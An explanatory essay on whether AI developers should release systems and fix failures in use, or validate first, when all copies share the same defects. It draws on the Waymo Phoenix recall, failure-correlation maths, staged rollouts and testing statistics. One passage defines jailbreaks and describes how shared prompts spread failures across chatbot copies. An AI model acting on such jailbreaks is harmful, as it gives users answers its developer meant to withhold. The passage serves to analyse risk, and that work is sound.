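# Deploy-and-fix versus validate-first: finding AI failures when every copy shares the same errors

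## What the two strategies are and what it means for copies to fail together

Deploy-and-fix means releasing an AI system, finding its failures in real use and repairing them. AI companies often call this iterative deployment. Validate-first means withholding release until tests or analysis give a stated level of confidence that the system is safe. Makers of other products face the same choice, but AI developers often run thousands or millions of copies of one system at once. Because the copies all run the same software, they share any defect in it, though a single repair can reach them all.

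Pure cases of either strategy are hard to find. A developer that tests for a year will still watch the system after release, because no test covers everything users will do with it, and a developer that relies on real use will still run some tests first. The strategies differ mostly in how much evidence the developer wants before giving the system to more people, and in how fast it can withdraw the system. Both strategies use several of the same tools. In a staged rollout, the developer releases a version to a small share of copies or users and widens the release if no problem appears. Monitoring means watching the running copies for signs of failure. A rollback returns all copies to an earlier version. A recall is a formal notice that a product has a safety defect, with a remedy, which for software is often a remote update.

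OpenAI began a staged release of its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026, giving them first to a small group of trusted partners and planning a general release for the following weeks. The US government had asked for the limited start, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI also set tight safeguards against misuse for hacking, which blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on its earlier models. It called this its iterative deployment approach, in which it starts conservatively and then adjusts based on real use.

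A second episode from the same summer combines the two strategies more thoroughly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work unattended for long periods. OpenAI let some of its own staff use the model under monitoring, which revealed failures that the existing pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole work sessions and then restored limited access. It took this as support for iterative deployment. The episode seems to support a very small first release at least as well, since the failures appeared while few people had the model and OpenAI could switch it off.

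### Why the copies are exact

A copy is one running instance of a piece of software or a set of model weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's behaviour), such as one car in a robotaxi fleet or one chatbot session. Developers run many copies of the same model because training a leading model takes resources that few organisations have, while running another instance is cheap by comparison. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) concludes that a small number of similar models will therefore probably power many of the AI agents in use, and that those agents will share failure modes, security vulnerabilities and biases.

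The copies are exact. In April 2024 Jason Clinton of the AI company Anthropic said that every server for its Claude models loaded the same model file from a "frozen pristine copy" and ran exactly the same software. He said the file never changed after launch, in a statement reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024). Two sessions can still give different answers to the same question, because chatbots usually pick their words partly at random and because each session has its own history. So a defect in a language model often raises the chance of failure equally in every copy, whereas a defect in ordinary software might cause a failure every time.

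If one driver at a taxi company with a thousand human drivers misjudges trailers, the other 999 probably do not, and retraining that driver does not improve the others. In a fleet of a thousand robotaxis on one software version, either every car misjudges trailers or none do. The company can pool data from all the cars, so a situation too rare for any one car to meet in years may turn up somewhere in the fleet within weeks, and the repair then goes to every car. Copying also helps validate-first, since a test of one copy is evidence about all the others. But if one copy has a defect, they all do, so the company has no unaffected cars to fall back on while engineers fix it.

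Similarly, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, suggests imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message, because Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". A mistake in such a policy affects everyone who sends that message. The document also says that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt others.

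### Defects and triggers

A defect is a fault in the software or model that causes a failure when a trigger, meaning a particular input or situation, occurs. Computer scientists have long distinguished defects from triggers. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls a fault dormant until an input activates it. An active fault produces an error, which is a wrong state inside the system. Many errors never affect the service that users receive, and only those that do cause a failure.

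The distinction matters because a system with no recorded failures may have no serious defect, or it may have one that hasn't been triggered yet. If the systems are exact copies, any such defect is in all of them. Avižienis and colleagues add that most of the faults left in large, complex software are "elusive", meaning that they are triggered by intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests that occur rarely and can be very hard to reproduce. This makes both strategies harder, because a test before release is unlikely to hit the combination, and after a failure in real use the developer may struggle to work out what triggered it.

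### How copies fail together

Failures are correlated when several copies fail together more often than they would if they failed independently. Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses one good loan applicant in twenty. Three banks whose models err independently would all refuse the same good applicant about once in 8,000 cases. If all three use the same model on the same data, they all refuse one good applicant in twenty, and applying to the other two banks doesn't help. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies this situation and argues that people should judge such models by the chance that all of them fail the same person, as well as by each model's error rate.

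Engineers have standard terms for failures of this sort. Electropedia, an international vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines *common cause failures* (2015) as failures of several items that "would otherwise be considered independent" but that result from a single cause. It defines *common mode failures* (2024) as failures of several items in the same manner, possibly from different causes. Both entries note that such failures make redundancy less effective; a backup helps little if it breaks when the original does. Neither definition specifies when the failures happen, so a shared defect is a single cause whether the copies fail within one minute or over ten years. For a developer who plans to repair after the first failure, timing is most of what matters, and it depends on how the trigger reaches the copies.

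Sometimes the triggers are independent, meaning they reach different copies at unrelated times. One car meets a strangely loaded trailer in March, and another car meets a different one in August. Every car has the defect, but the failures are spread out over time, so the March failure can serve as a warning for the rest of the fleet. Deploy-and-fix works best in this case, because a repair that is ready by April prevents the August failure.

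A shared trigger is one event that reaches many copies at once, such as a blackout that turns off every traffic light in a city, a faulty update, or a prompt published to a large audience. The first failure and the thousandth may be minutes apart, which leaves little time to learn from the first. A faulty update is awkward because it arrives through the same channel the developer relies on for repairs.

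Failures can also pass from one copy to the next. Avižienis and colleagues explain that when any component delivers wrong output to another that depends on it, the first one's failure becomes a fault in the second one's surroundings and can carry the error onward. For example, an AI agent might write a false statement into a shared file that other agents then read and act on. People can spread failures too. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give answers its developer trained or configured it to refuse, and a user who finds one can share it with others, who try it on their own copies. Each failure of this kind makes the next more likely, so the number of failures can grow slowly at first and then faster. This kind of spread is hard to separate cleanly from a common trigger, because a jailbreak shared between friends passes from copy to copy, but once somebody posts it on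 a popular forum it behaves more like a single event that reaches everyone.

### Two cars and one pickup truck

Two robotaxis from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix, Arizona, on 11 December 2023, a small and well-documented example of copies failing together. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the federal road-safety regulator, describes what happened. A tow truck was driving straight ahead in the shared center turn lane, pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the travel lane on the right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and struck the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup, which was still spread across more than one lane. Both contacts were at low relative speed and nobody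 was hurt. Neither car had riders aboard, according to Waymo's blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024).

The defect was in the software's prediction of where the pickup would go next, which was wrong because the pickup persistently pointed in a different direction from the truck towing it. Waymo reported that 444 vehicles were potentially involved and estimated that 100 per cent of them had the defect. The share can be far lower in a recall over a badly made part, because only some of the parts are faulty. The filing dates the affected systems from 17 March 2022, so the defect may have gone unnoticed for up to 21 months. By February 2024 the company's cars had driven more than ten million miles without a human driver, and the filing lists no earlier collision of this kind. Ten million miles spread evenly over 444 cars is about 22,500 miles each, so one car's record would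 very likely have shown no sign of the defect.

Both collisions had the same trigger, a single badly towed pickup. Gilboy (2024), in *Waymo AVs Recalled After Hitting Same Truck Two Separate Times Within Minutes*, points out that they happened in different locations. The pickup travelled on after the first collision until it met another car running the same software, and the first car passed nothing to the second. If the triggers had been independent, the second car would have had to meet a different badly towed vehicle within minutes of the first collision, and Waymo considered even one such encounter exceptionally rare.

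Response time is the time from the first failure until the developer has stopped or repaired the affected copies. Waymo told the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), about the collisions on 15 December. It began sending out a tested software update on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and updated the last affected car on 12 January 2024, 32 days after them. Its ride service ran throughout. This was quick for a vehicle repair, but far too slow to prevent the second car's collision. Only a much faster response, such as an order halting every car nearby, could have done that.

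Waymo reported the recall on 13 February 2024, a month after it had updated the whole fleet. It was the company's first, according to The Hill's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving taxis crash in December*. A recall normally tells owners to bring a vehicle in, but Waymo owned all the cars and described the notice as a way to inform the public of an update under way since December. The notice still had legal weight. In its reply, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), NHTSA asked for an amended filing explaining how Waymo had determined which vehicles were affected, and reminded the company that the law forbids putting vehicles with a reported defect into commerce until they are remedied. A recall also doesn't always mean the repair is finished. When Waymo recalled its software in May 2026 because cars might slow but not stop for flooded lanes, the fleet had received only an interim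 remedy, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

### What deploy-and-fix depends on

Deploy-and-fix worked in Phoenix. Waymo corrected all 444 cars after two were scraped, and it is hard to think of a test that would have included that particular tow truck. But the result depended on circumstances Waymo did not control. If all 444 cars had met the trigger within the same 15 minutes, an update nine days later would not have prevented any of the failures. If the cars had been carrying passengers at motorway speed, even two failures might have been too many.

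Deploy-and-fix is a sound way to find an AI system's faults only if three conditions hold. The early failures must be noticeable, and few enough at first to serve as a warning. The developer must be able to stop or repair the copies before many more of them fail. Any loss in the meantime must be bearable, which rules out an unrecoverable loss, meaning harm so large, or so damaging to the means of repair, that no later fix can make up for it. Developers can calculate how quickly they will find a shared defect in a fleet, since this is partly a matter of probability, but it is much harder to establish in advance whether a loss would be recoverable.

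OpenAI is the best-known advocate of learning from release. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* makes iterative deployment a core principle, though it allows for restricting deployment to constrained settings and trusted users when risks grow. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, objected that this tips it toward releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Anthropic long had a rule closer to validate-first, under which it committed to pause development and deployment if required safeguards were not ready. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company has since revised the policy and now regards some of the old commitments as sensible only under certain conditions.

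## Probability models of finding a shared defect through use

Suppose a developer runs N copies of a system, all with the same defect. Triggers reach each copy at random times, independently of the other copies. Let λ be the average number of failures per copy per day. For a language model, which may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, λ is the rate of triggers multiplied by the chance that a trigger causes a failure. The fleet fails Nλ times a day on average, so the developer waits an average of 1/(Nλ) days for the first failure.

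The other copies keep running while the developer works on a repair. If the response time is τ days, they produce another Nλτ failures on average, which makes about 1 + Nλτ failures in all.

With λ = 0.001, each copy fails about once in 1,000 days. A fleet of 100 copies has its first failure after ten days on average, and a fleet of 10,000 after less than two and a half hours. If the repair takes nine days, as long as Waymo took to begin sending out its update after the Phoenix collisions, the small fleet has about 1.9 failures. The large fleet has about 91, or 48 times as many, even though its first failure reveals the defect a hundred times sooner.

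In either fleet, the first failure takes an average of 1,000 days of running one copy, and the larger fleet accumulates that use faster. To hold the number of failures at 1.9 while growing from 100 copies to 10,000, the developer would have to cut its response time from nine days to about two hours. However, an individual user runs less risk in the large fleet, even though more users are harmed. Dividing the total by N gives 1/N + λτ failures per copy, which for a nine-day response time is 1.9 per cent in the small fleet and 0.9 per cent in the large one.

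This calculation assumes that the developer recognises the first failure. If it recognises only a share r of failures, an average of 1/r occur before it starts a repair, and the expected total becomes 1/r + Nλτ. For example, if the developer recognises one failure in twenty, about 20 occur before it starts a repair, regardless of fleet size.

The Phoenix case is a favorable example. Waymo's cars had used the affected software for up to 634 days before a badly towed pickup exposed the defect. If the fleet met one such pickup every 634 days, it would meet about 0.05 on average in the 32 days Waymo needed to update every car. One event is weak evidence for a rate, and the fleet may have driven far more in some months than in others. But even if the expected number were several times higher, Waymo would probably finish the update before the fleet met another such pickup.

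### When one trigger reaches many copies

Suppose instead that a common trigger arrives at rate μ and a share q of the N copies fail each time. The developer waits 1/μ on average for the first event, however many copies it runs. When the event comes, Nq copies fail together, with no earlier failure as a warning. With 10,000 copies and q = 20 per cent, that is 2,000 failures. A faster response helps much less than it does with independent triggers, where cutting τ towards zero reduces the total to a single failure. Here it can only prevent a second event, because the first Nq failures happen before the developer can respond.

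Average failure rates don't reveal which of the two situations a developer is in. Let p be the chance that a given copy fails in some period, such as a day. The average number of failures in the fleet is Np whether the copies fail independently or together, because averages add up regardless of how the quantities depend on each other. Variances do not add up in the same way. Each copy contributes p(1−p) to the variance, and each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs of copies contributes a covariance of ρp(1−p), where ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two copies. Adding these gives

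Variance = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ].

If ρ is zero, the bracket equals one and the number of failures stays close to its average. If ρ is one, the bracket equals N.

Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 0.001 chance of failing in a period, so that every case in the table averages one failure per period. Suppose also that the loss becomes unrecoverable when more than 100 copies fail at once, meaning within the time the developer needs to respond.

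| How the failures arise | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 100 failures in a period |
|---|---|---|
| Independent triggers | 1.0 | less than 1 in 10^160 |
| Common trigger, every copy fails | 31.6 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Common trigger, each copy fails with 20% chance | 14.1 | 1 in 200 |
| Common trigger, each copy fails with 5% chance | 7.1 | less than 1 in 100 billion |

With independent triggers, the unrecoverable loss will never happen in practice. With a common trigger that fails every copy, it has a 63 per cent chance of happening at some point in 1,000 periods. The fleet also looks better beforehand. After 100 periods without a repair, the fleet with independent triggers has had about 100 failures, while the fleet with the common trigger has a 90 per cent chance of a spotless record. (How little a spotless record proves is a matter for the statistics of testing.)

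When a trigger gives each copy a 20 per cent chance of failing, the correlation is only about 0.2 and the standard deviation is less than half of what it is when every copy fails, but the chance of unrecoverable loss is five times as high. The average number of failures is fixed, so a trigger that affects fewer copies has to occur more often, and 200 failures are still over the limit. At 5 per cent, each event causes about 50 failures, which is under the limit. Lowering the correlation between copies therefore does not necessarily make a disaster less likely. The risk depends on how often an event is large enough to cross the limit, which the variance indicates only roughly.

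### The beta factor

Reliability engineers have a standard way of splitting failures into individual and common ones. The nuclear industry, which relies on backup equipment, led the early work. The engineer K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lectures from a Norwegian university, describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. It divides the failure rate of one unit into two parts:

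λ = (1−β)λ + βλ.

The first part covers failures that affect one unit alone, and the second covers failures from a cause that affects every unit at once. The factor β is therefore the share of a unit's failures with a common cause.

Even a small β accounts for nearly all the risk of a very large failure. In the fleet of 1,000 copies, a β of 5 per cent gives a 0.00005 chance per period that all the copies fail together. If a period is one day, that is about once in 55 years. The other 95 per cent of failures add practically nothing to the chance that more than 100 copies fail in the same period, so halving them would barely change it. If β were 30 per cent, all the copies would fail together about once in nine years.

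β is hard to know, so engineers often set it by expert judgement or with a checklist. One checklist from 1987 gives values from 30 per cent for the worst answers to 0.1 per cent for the best. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gives 0.5 to 5 per cent for the units that process signals and 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and the parts that carry out the response. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that its scores seem a bit arbitrary and come without explanation. Borrowing these values for an AI fleet would be a mistake, because they describe a handful of devices in an industrial plant. The lectures also list "same software" as only one of about ten things that can make units fail together, along with the same design, procedures, environment and location, and robotaxis in one city share nearly all of them.

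The beta-factor model also assumes that a common cause fails every unit, which can be too pessimistic. The binomial failure rate model, which Vesely proposed in 1977, instead assumes that shocks arrive at random and that each one fails each unit with a fixed probability. The shock rate corresponds to μ above and the probability to q. Rausand and Lundteigen apply the model to a safety system that works as long as one of its three identical channels does. Each channel fails on its own five times per million hours, shocks come ten times per million hours, and each shock has a 20 per cent chance of failing each channel. With yearly tests, the system is out of action about 0.037 per cent of the time, compared with 0.002 per cent without the shocks. The shocks therefore account for about 94 per cent of the risk, although fewer than one in a hundred fails all three channels.

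The rate of shocks in this model is hard to estimate because somebody has to record all of them, including those that caused no failure, which are easy to miss. In AI, likewise, a prompt that many people try without success on a chatbot is a common trigger that happened to make no copies fail, and the developer may have no record of it.

Engineers can reduce β by making the units less alike, such as by using different hardware or software as backup. *Monoculture Robust Learning* gives a theoretical reason why this can help less than expected with models that learn from data. Models trained on the same dataset may share its gaps. If one in 10,000 cases in the population is of a certain kind, a random dataset of 10,000 examples has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of that kind, and every model trained on it may then fail on such cases. Doubling the dataset cuts this chance to about 14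 per cent, but training more models on the same data does not change it.

### Staged rollout

A staged rollout is meant to warn the developer while few copies are at risk. Software engineers call the first stage a canary, after the birds miners used to detect gas. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter by Google engineers published by O'Reilly, defines canarying as releasing a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating the result. Engineers can compare that part with the rest of the service, which acts as a control.

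Let the first stage contain a share f of the N copies, and let the developer watch it for T days. With independent triggers, the stage fails fNλ times a day on average, and the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − exp(−fNλT).

With a common trigger of rate μ, the chance is

1 − exp(−μT),

whatever f is. Having more copies in the stage does not make the trigger come any sooner.

Suppose the full fleet has 10,000 copies, the first stage runs 1 per cent of them for 14 days, and λ is 0.001 per copy per day. The expected number of failures in that stage is 1.4, and the chance of revealing the defect is about 75 per cent. If the defect instead appears only when a common trigger affects all copies at once, and that trigger comes once a year on average, the chance is about 4 per cent. Doubling the stage to 200 copies raises the first chance to 94 per cent but does not change the second.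 The developer would need to watch for about 17 months to have a 75 per cent chance of seeing the yearly trigger.

Adding stages makes a defect with independent triggers much easier to find. If the defect doesn't appear in the first stage and the developer moves to 1,000 copies, it can expect one failure a day, and the chance of two more weeks without a failure is below one in a million. But three consecutive two-week stages still have only an 11 per cent chance of including the yearly common trigger. A developer that worries mainly about common triggers should therefore keep the first stage small and run it for a long time, although this delays the wider release.

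Ordinary software practice is much quicker. *Canary Release*, a guide on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, suggests that a canary rollout should finish within minutes or hours. That is long enough to reveal a defect that shows up in one request in a thousand on a busy website. In the example above, however, a three-hour stage would have a 1.2 per cent chance of revealing the independently triggered defect and a 0.03 per cent chance of revealing the other.

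The common-trigger formula also assumes that the trigger reaches the first stage and causes at least one copy there to fail. If q is 20 per cent, at least one copy in a stage of 100 is practically certain to fail. If q is 1 per cent, more than a third of trigger events will cause no failures in that stage. The location of the first copies also matters, because a blackout in one city does not test cars on trial in another.

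A faulty update differs from other common triggers because the developer decides when it arrives. If the update makes copies fail, the developer sees this almost at once in the first stage and can stop before sending it to the rest. When the trigger comes from outside, staging mainly limits the loss. If the yearly trigger strikes during the first stage and makes 20 per cent of the copies fail, the developer loses 20 copies instead of 2,000. But this limit lasts only until the stage ends. Once all 10,000 copies are running, the trigger has a 63 per cent chance of striking within the next year, and two weeks without it during the first stage barely change that chance.

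The developer could also create the trigger deliberately, for example by switching off the traffic lights on a test track. This can raise μ from once a year to once an afternoon, but only for triggers somebody has thought of.

### How much to release when harm may be irreversible

These formulas describe what happens after a developer has chosen the size of a release. Economists have studied the choice itself, in particular whether it is better to delay an irreversible step until one knows more. The classic treatment, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), concerns natural resources. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument in its simplest form. An owner can develop a tract of land now, develop it in a second period, or preserve it throughout. Development is permanent.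 The owner does not yet know whether the land will be worth more developed or preserved, but will find out at the start of the second period.

An owner who develops now gets the first-period benefit and then whatever development turns out to be worth. An owner who waits gives up the first-period benefit but can pick the better use once the facts are in. Someone who ignores the prospect of learning will undervalue waiting, by the amount

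E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve]),

where E stands for the average over what the future may bring. The first term lets the owner choose after learning the facts, and the second makes the owner choose beforehand on averages alone. The difference can never be negative. This is the option value of waiting, and it does not depend on any dislike of risk.

Suppose releasing an AI system now would bring a benefit of 4 in the first period. In the second period it would bring 10 if it is safe, which has a 90 per cent chance, and a loss of 60 if it is harmful. The expected value of the second period is 9 − 6 = 3, so releasing now is worth 7 in all. A developer who expects to learn nothing by waiting values the wait at 3, and so releases now. A developer who will know by the second period whether the system is safe can release it then only if it is, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9,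 so waiting is better. The option value is 9 − 3 = 6, which is the expected loss avoided. If the first-period benefit were above 6, releasing now would be better even for the second developer.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the release is irreversible, since a developer who could withdraw the system in the second period would keep the choice either way. The second is that waiting brings information. In a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD likewise lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more as necessary conditions for this option value. The first assumption fits some AI systems much better than others. A company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall model weights it has published or undo harm users have already suffered.

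*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends this reasoning from a single decision to the spread of AI through an economy. In the model, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but might cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, the sectors using the new technology suffer damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some of them cannot switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology when its extra output today exceeds the expected loss, which is the current yearly chance of a disaster, times the chance of being unable to switch back, times the value of everything lost from then on.

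As years pass without a disaster, people have reason to think one is less likely to come. In the paper's numerical example, they start with a 20 per cent belief that a disaster is coming and expect that, if it is, it will take 20 years on average to arrive. By the paper's updating rule, the belief falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 per cent after 40. Adoption should therefore start slowly, in the sectors where the damage would be smallest, and accelerate later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year and the old one at 2 per cent.

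If the new technology grows at 3.8 per cent instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. The paper gives two reasons why faster growth slows adoption. Faster growth makes the eventual damage larger. It also moves more of the technology's total value into the distant future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little of it. This result holds only when the damage in a sector would exceed the technology's output there. For smaller damages, faster growth speeds up adoption.

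The 40-year estimate deserves little weight because it depends on guesses, such as half of all sectors being unable to switch back and damages of one to five times a sector's output. The claim that a firm will adopt too early if it bears only part of the damage seems more reliable. Taxes could correct this. The paper also considers a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with little potential for harm adopt freely while the dangerous ones wait until a set date. This is a staged rollout by sector instead of by number of copies.

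In this model people learn only from the passage of time, so an economy that adopted nothing would find out just as soon whether the disaster was coming. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that society can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they grant that early adoption might speed up learning, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. Their assumption closely resembles the detection formula for a common trigger, which does not depend on the size of the release.

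Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces this assumption. Gans's model has two periods, and the chance of detecting a harmful system in the first equals the share of the economy that adopts it. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, that it also does damage of 4 per period if the system is harmful, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. If the chance is 35 per cent, full adoption in the first period loses 0.4 on average, but it shows whether the system is harmful, and there is a 65 per cent chance that the system is harmless and yields another 0.9. The expected total is about 0.19, so full adoption is the right choice, provided that society can withdraw the system if it proves harmful.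 With learning, adoption is worthwhile up to about a 39 per cent chance of harm.

If adoption is irreversible, a planner must weigh the benefit of learning from use against the risk of being unable to withdraw a harmful technology. At a 20 per cent chance of harm, a planner who could learn nothing would adopt everywhere, while one who learns from use should adopt in about 69 per cent of the economy. At 27 per cent, a planner who could learn nothing would not adopt at all, while one who learns from use should adopt in about 45 per cent. (The January 2024 draft has algebraic errors in its solutions, so these figures come from its payoff functions.) Gans finds that when learning can take place in a laboratory instead, it has no effect on adoption if adoption is reversible and can only delay it otherwise.

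Gans's case for wide release also assumes that learning grows in proportion to adoption, which is not true for independently triggered defects. In the rollout example, 1 per cent of the copies had a 75 per cent chance of revealing the defect within two weeks, and 3 per cent would have had more than a 98 per cent chance. Releasing more copies than that adds failures but hardly any information. For such defects, the need to learn from use therefore justifies only a small release. If the trigger is an outside event common to all copies, it comes no sooner in a wide release than in a small one.

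The argument is stronger for harms that arise from wide use itself. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the paper, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. A trial in one school might show whether its pupils learn less, but it could not show what happens to exams and university admissions once every pupil has the same assistant. But Acemoglu and Lensman also use schools as their example of irreversibility, because once secondary schools have adopted language models, it may be impossible to withdraw them, even if the models turn out to harm learning.

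## How much safety testing can establish before release

A developer that wants to validate first has to decide how many tests without a failure are enough. Suppose each test fails with the same unknown probability p, and no test affects the next. The chance of n tests in a row without a failure is (1−p)^n. The developer can reject any value of p that would have given such a clean run less than a 5 per cent chance. The borderline value satisfies

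(1−p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1−p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1−p) is very close to −p, so the upper bound is

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate in similar cases is about 3/n. That bound is about 1 per cent after 300 tests and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

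The rule describes only how unlikely a bad system would be to pass the test. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that p lies below 3/n, because the chance that the system is good also depends on how likely it was to be good before testing, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

The tests must also be independent, which is a problem for fleets whose copies share the same errors. In the earlier fleet of 1,000 copies, a common trigger makes every copy fail at once, on average once in 1,000 periods, so the true failure rate is 0.1 per cent. After 100 periods without a failure, a developer who counts each copy separately has 100,000 clean trials and an upper bound of 0.003 per cent on the failure rate. The true rate is 33 times higher. Because the trigger affects every copy or none, there have been only 100 independent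 trials, and the correct bound is 3 per cent.

### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock applied the rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile is a trial, a developer needs about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are far more common, so showing the same for injuries takes only 3.9 million miles without one.

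Many safe cars would fail this test. A car with half the human death rate would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Showing that cars are safer than human drivers takes many more miles than showing that they are no worse. Kalra and Paddock put the requirement at 11 billion miles if the cars are 20 per cent safer and the developer wants an 80 per cent chance of showing it.

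In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) objects that a fleet of 100 cars is an arbitrary choice. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day on 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock require for a precise estimate of the death rate would take 14 years instead of 400, and 275 million miles would take just over five months. The objection is fair, but it doesn't make validate-first workable, because putting 100,000 cars on public roads is already a large release.

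Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's safety analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles, almost exactly the distance in the 2016 calculation. But Waymo drove those miles in its paid passenger service, and it changed the software during that period, including after the Phoenix collisions.

The 3/n rule applies to one fixed system in unchanging conditions. If 27 unrelated versions had each driven ten million miles without a death, the bound for the latest version would be 30 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the human rate. Successive versions are related and may share most of their code, but a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can make a system worse without limit. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run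 the repaired software for a long time.

Every repair under deploy-and-fix weakens some of the evidence from earlier use, as does moving to new cities or faster roads. Zhao and colleagues suggest that changes to the rest of the software may matter less if a simple, separate safety system prevents most accidents, for example by stopping the car, and that system stays the same. Strigini, quoted by Jones, accepts that the assumption of an unchanging car is normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful because it shows how overconfident some safety claims are even under the best possible conditions.

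### Failures too rare to test for

Aircraft makers face a much stricter target of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

They then ask what somebody with no prior opinion of a program should conclude from t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failing comes out at

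t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has even odds of running another 1,000 without one. To have even odds of a billion hours without a failure, the developer must first observe a billion such hours, which is about 114,000 years.

Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a first failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for over a million years on average before failing, while 10,000 copies would produce a first failure in 114 years. Because flight computers were expensive, Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies. Software running on ordinary servers is far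 cheaper to copy, and a million copies would cut the average wait to about 14 months.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after nearly 20 years. They agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. But longer tests leave other doubts, such as whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that marks each result right or wrong can be trusted.

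The test inputs also have to resemble those in real use and occur in the same proportions. According to the 1993 paper, the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and nobody knew how to convert a result from one setting to another. Engineers can often avoid this problem with physical structures by testing them under a heavier load than they will ever carry. Testing software under a heavier load doesn't provide the same safety margin, because software failures usually come from particular combinations of events. A program that copes with a heavy load may still fail on an unusual light one.

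Developers can also test a system, repair each fault as it appears, and extrapolate the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system whose average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for one experimental program and found that it would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs, but that finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

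### Starting from some confidence

Developers normally have reasons to trust a system before its first day on the road, such as simulations, careful design and experience with similar products. Bayesian methods combine this prior confidence with the results of testing. The difficulty is that a little remaining doubt can dominate the answer. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which an analysis puts the chance of an accident at one in ten million per mission. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the analysis is right, and that the true figure is otherwise one in 100. The overall chance is then

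0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or one in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Safe operation can reduce this doubt quickly. A system with a one-in-100 accident rate would have less than a 1 per cent chance of completing 500 missions safely, so after 500 safe missions the overall figure falls to about one in 135,000.

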